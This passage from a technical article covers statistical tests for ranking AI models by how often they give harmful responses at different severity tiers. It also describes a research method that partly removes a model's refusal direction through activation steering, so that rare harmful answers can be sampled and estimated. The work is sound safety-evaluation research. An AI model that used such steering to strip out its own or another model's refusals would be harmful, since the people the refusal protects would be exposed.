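For scores on a continuous scale, as explained earlier, no valid test for dominance over the whole range beats declaring dominance at random 5% of the time without further assumptions. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024) explain why in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*. For almost any pair of distributions in which one dominates the other, there are pairs arbitrarily close to it in which neither does.

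Suppose evaluators measure the financial loss that each response causes, and one AI agent does better than another at every level of loss in the sample. The better agent might still have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a larger loss than the other ever could. It would then not dominate the other agent, and no realistic sample could rule out that possibility.

Davidson and Duclos respond by testing *restricted dominance*, which covers only a range of outcomes where the sample has enough data. Fixed tiers have a similar effect. All losses above some amount count as severe, so evaluators only need to compare how often they occur. Four tiers require comparing three shares, and a large enough sample can settle each comparison unless the true shares are equal. However, the comparison ignores differences within the severe tier, so the enormous loss counts the same as any other severe loss.

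Baíllo and colleagues instead test whether dominance *almost* holds, meaning that the violation ratio is below a chosen limit. This works well for losses in pounds, but for ordinal tiers the ratio depends on the step sizes chosen between them.

More cuts make dominance harder to establish. For two four-tier scales, the intersection-union test would have to pass at all 68 closed sets. In *Stochastic dominance with ordinal variables*, Yalonetzky derives dominance conditions for several ordinal variables together, extends an existing test to them, and applies the method to wellbeing in Peru.

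### Ties in permutation tests

A permutation test pools the responses from two models, then repeatedly shuffles the model labels and recalculates the difference between the models. Under the null hypothesis that the models have identical profiles, every shuffle is equally likely, so the test remains valid when responses fall in the same tier.

Under a null of dominance, the profiles may differ, so this argument no longer works. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026) proved in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* that a permutation test is still valid when the data are continuous and have no ties. Their test uses the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest amount by which the supposedly better group's cumulative share exceeds the other's. The test is valid because a false rejection is most likely when the two distributions are identical, and shuffling reproduces that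 case.

They could neither prove nor disprove the same result for discrete data, although their simulations suggest the test may be valid. Breaking ties at random would restore the guarantee, but then two evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same responses. Bugni and colleagues instead offer a critical value that remains valid with ties. It tends to be too cautious when there are few categories, so they also provide a lower critical value based on the number of categories. The lower value helps most when there are ten or fewer categories.

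Even a valid test of this kind is poorly suited to rare severe responses, because it measures the gap at every cut in percentage points. With 1,000 responses from each model, the default version rejects only if the gap is at least 5.5 points. Suppose one model gives 30 severe responses where another gives 30 serious ones, and their other responses match. The gap is only 3 points, so the test wouldn't reject the claim that the first model dominates, even with the lower critical value. Yet Fisher's exact test at the severe cut gives a p-value below one in a billion. For safety work, evaluators should use a test that compares each gap with the sampling error at its own cut.

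### Repeated and shared prompts

Repeating prompts increases the number of responses without making them independent. Model Q, described earlier, always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A test with 50 prompts, each tried 20 times, would find no failures 36% of the time. A test with 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly find at least one.

The bound therefore depends on whether the evaluator is estimating the severe rate on the tested prompts or on new prompts of the same kind. Suppose a model gives 30,000 clean responses, 100 to each of 300 prompts. These responses support an upper bound of 0.01% on its average severe rate over those 300 prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about new prompts. If each prompt either always or never produces a severe response, the evaluator has effectively made only 300 observations, and the bound for new prompts is 1%.

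*Clustered standard errors* are a common adjustment that accounts for similarity among responses to the same prompt or to questions about the same passage. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on this adjustment still contained the true value less often than stated when samples were small. When no responses are severe, the clustered standard error is also zero.

Giving both models the same prompts can make a comparison much more precise. If each model gives one response per prompt, an evaluator can use the exact version of McNemar's test. It excludes prompts on which both models or neither gave a severe response, and tests whether one model gave more of the remaining severe responses than chance would explain. The p-value therefore depends on how often the two models give severe responses to the same prompts.

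| Severe responses | No overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A against B (10 and 20) | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| C against A (4 and 10) | 0.09 | 0.016 |

If B also failed severely on all 10 prompts where A did, B's other 10 severe failures would be on prompts where A had none, and the evidence against B would be strong. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether this happened, which is another reason to publish the table of tier combinations for each pair of models.

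An intersection-union test can use the paired version at every cut. Davidson's sequel, also titled *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, extended the test of non-dominance to correlated samples like these and to higher orders of dominance. The method of Bugni and colleagues assumes independent samples, and they expect that paired data would need a different critical value. When each prompt has several responses, evaluators should resample whole prompts and keep both models' responses to each prompt together. Resampling still can't reveal severe failures that are missing from the sample.

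### Many pairs of models

The intersection-union test needs no correction for the number of cuts, but comparing several pairs of models still requires one. Four models make 12 possible claims of dominance, because either model in each of the six pairs might dominate. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each claim from 0.05 to about 0.004.

In the invented counts, one model dominates the other in three pairs. The tests establish two of those rankings, A over B and C over B, without the correction but none with it, because even the smaller p-value, 0.019, is too large. A leaderboard with a dozen models has 132 possible claims that one model dominates another, and would need far more data or far larger differences.

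Many evaluators don't need every comparison. A company deciding whether to replace its current model with one new version can specify that one comparison in advance and test it at the 5% level. If it tries ten candidates and reports only the best, it needs to correct for all ten comparisons.

### Merging a sparse tier

An evaluator with very few severe responses might combine them with the serious ones. The largest p-value for "A dominates B" then falls from 0.048 to 0.004, because the test no longer includes the severe cut, where the evidence was weakest. But the claim is also weaker, because it now covers only how often each model's responses are at least serious and how often they are at least minor.

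Merging tiers can also reverse a Hammond ranking. On the original tiers, C Hammond-dominates A. When severe and serious are combined, A first-order dominates C, as shown earlier, and therefore Hammond-dominates it too. The ranking reverses because merging gives the two tiers the same weight, so the doubling rule no longer applies between them.

The next table shows the first-order results for each way of merging two adjacent tiers.

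| Tiers merged | Pairs ranked | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | They cross |
| Severe and serious | 5 of 6 | A dominates |
| Serious and minor | 3 of 6 | They cross |
| Minor and harmless | 6 of 6 | C dominates |

A's developer and C's developer could each choose a merge that makes their own model dominate. Neither would have to change a single response.

Merging categories never reverses a first-order ranking. If one model's cumulative share is no higher than the other's at any of the original cuts, it is no higher at the cuts that remain. The ranking may become a tie if the models differed only at a cut that merging removed. Merging can also create a new ranking by removing a cut that made the profiles cross.

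Kaplan and Zhao's mental health comparison, described earlier, shows how much the grouping of categories can affect an analysis of real data. They had about 1,100 men in each year and a 25-category scale, and looked for percentiles at which they could conclude with 90% confidence that mental health was better in 2006 than in 2008. With all 25 categories, they found none. Combining the categories into groups of five produced only a narrow range, between 12.0% and 12.1%. Another grouping, which kept six middle categories separate and merged those at each end, produced five short ranges between the 10th and 21st percentiles. Each grouping can be legitimate, but an evaluator who tries several and reports one that finds a difference no longer has 90% confidence in the result.

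Evaluators should therefore decide on any merges before they see the results, give a reason that doesn't depend on which model benefits, and publish the original counts. A good reason might be that graders can't reliably tell two tiers apart. If the only reason is that the severe count is small, it is better to keep the severe cut and report that the comparison there is unresolved. For A and C, an evaluator could say that C's severe rate is probably lower, but that the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in C's favour to 0.2 points in A's.

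### Estimating very small probabilities

When severe responses are rare, observing enough of them takes many samples. Angell and colleagues, who ran the 10,000-sample tests described earlier, developed a method that needs fewer samples to estimate the probability that a model answers a given request harmfully. They use *importance sampling*, which draws responses from a modified version of the model that responds harmfully more often and then corrects the estimate for the modification.

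If x₁ to xₖ are k responses from the modified model, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum of [P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give that exact response, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the modified one would. The last term, h(xᵢ), is 1 if a judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives one once in 10. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, so it counts as 0.001. A sample of 500 answers from the modified model would contain about 50 harmful ones, and the estimated rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would find no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

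To build the modified model, the researchers compared the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. They found a direction associated with refusing and partly removed it as the model generated text, a technique called activation steering. Removing too little leaves harmful answers rare, while removing too much produces answers the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. They therefore blended the modified model's word choices with the original's, or switched back to the original partway through a response. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

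The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction would be more than a thousandfold in the simple example above, but it is smaller in practice because the correction factors vary widely from response to response. The researchers also applied the method to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each, and found that it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

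These results support the method for moderately rare harm. The comparison with direct sampling leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't validate the smallest estimates. One such estimate was about 5 in a trillion, for a request to Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Direct sampling is also imprecise when harmful answers are rare. For example, 10 harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

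The method also depends on the modified model producing every important kind of harmful answer that the original can. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may not reveal the problem. Evaluators also need access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside tests of the leading commercial models. Judging errors can distort the estimate too. In the example, a refusal is slightly more likely under the original model, so it has a correction factor of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal out of 500 responses, the error would add about 0.002 to the estimate, more than 20 times the true probability.

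Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast risk on new requests. If F(t) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% to make forecasts about the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. But they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the rest would have been rewordings of requests already in the 30%. Forecasting harm from new kinds of request is likely to be harder.

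The same approach could estimate a whole risk profile across severity tiers. The judge in this study scored answers on five levels, and the researchers counted the top two as harmful. Changing h(xᵢ) to mark responses in a given tier or any worse one would estimate the share of responses at least that severe. However, a modified model that often produces mildly harmful answers may still rarely produce severe ones, so evaluators would need to choose its settings with severe answers in mind.
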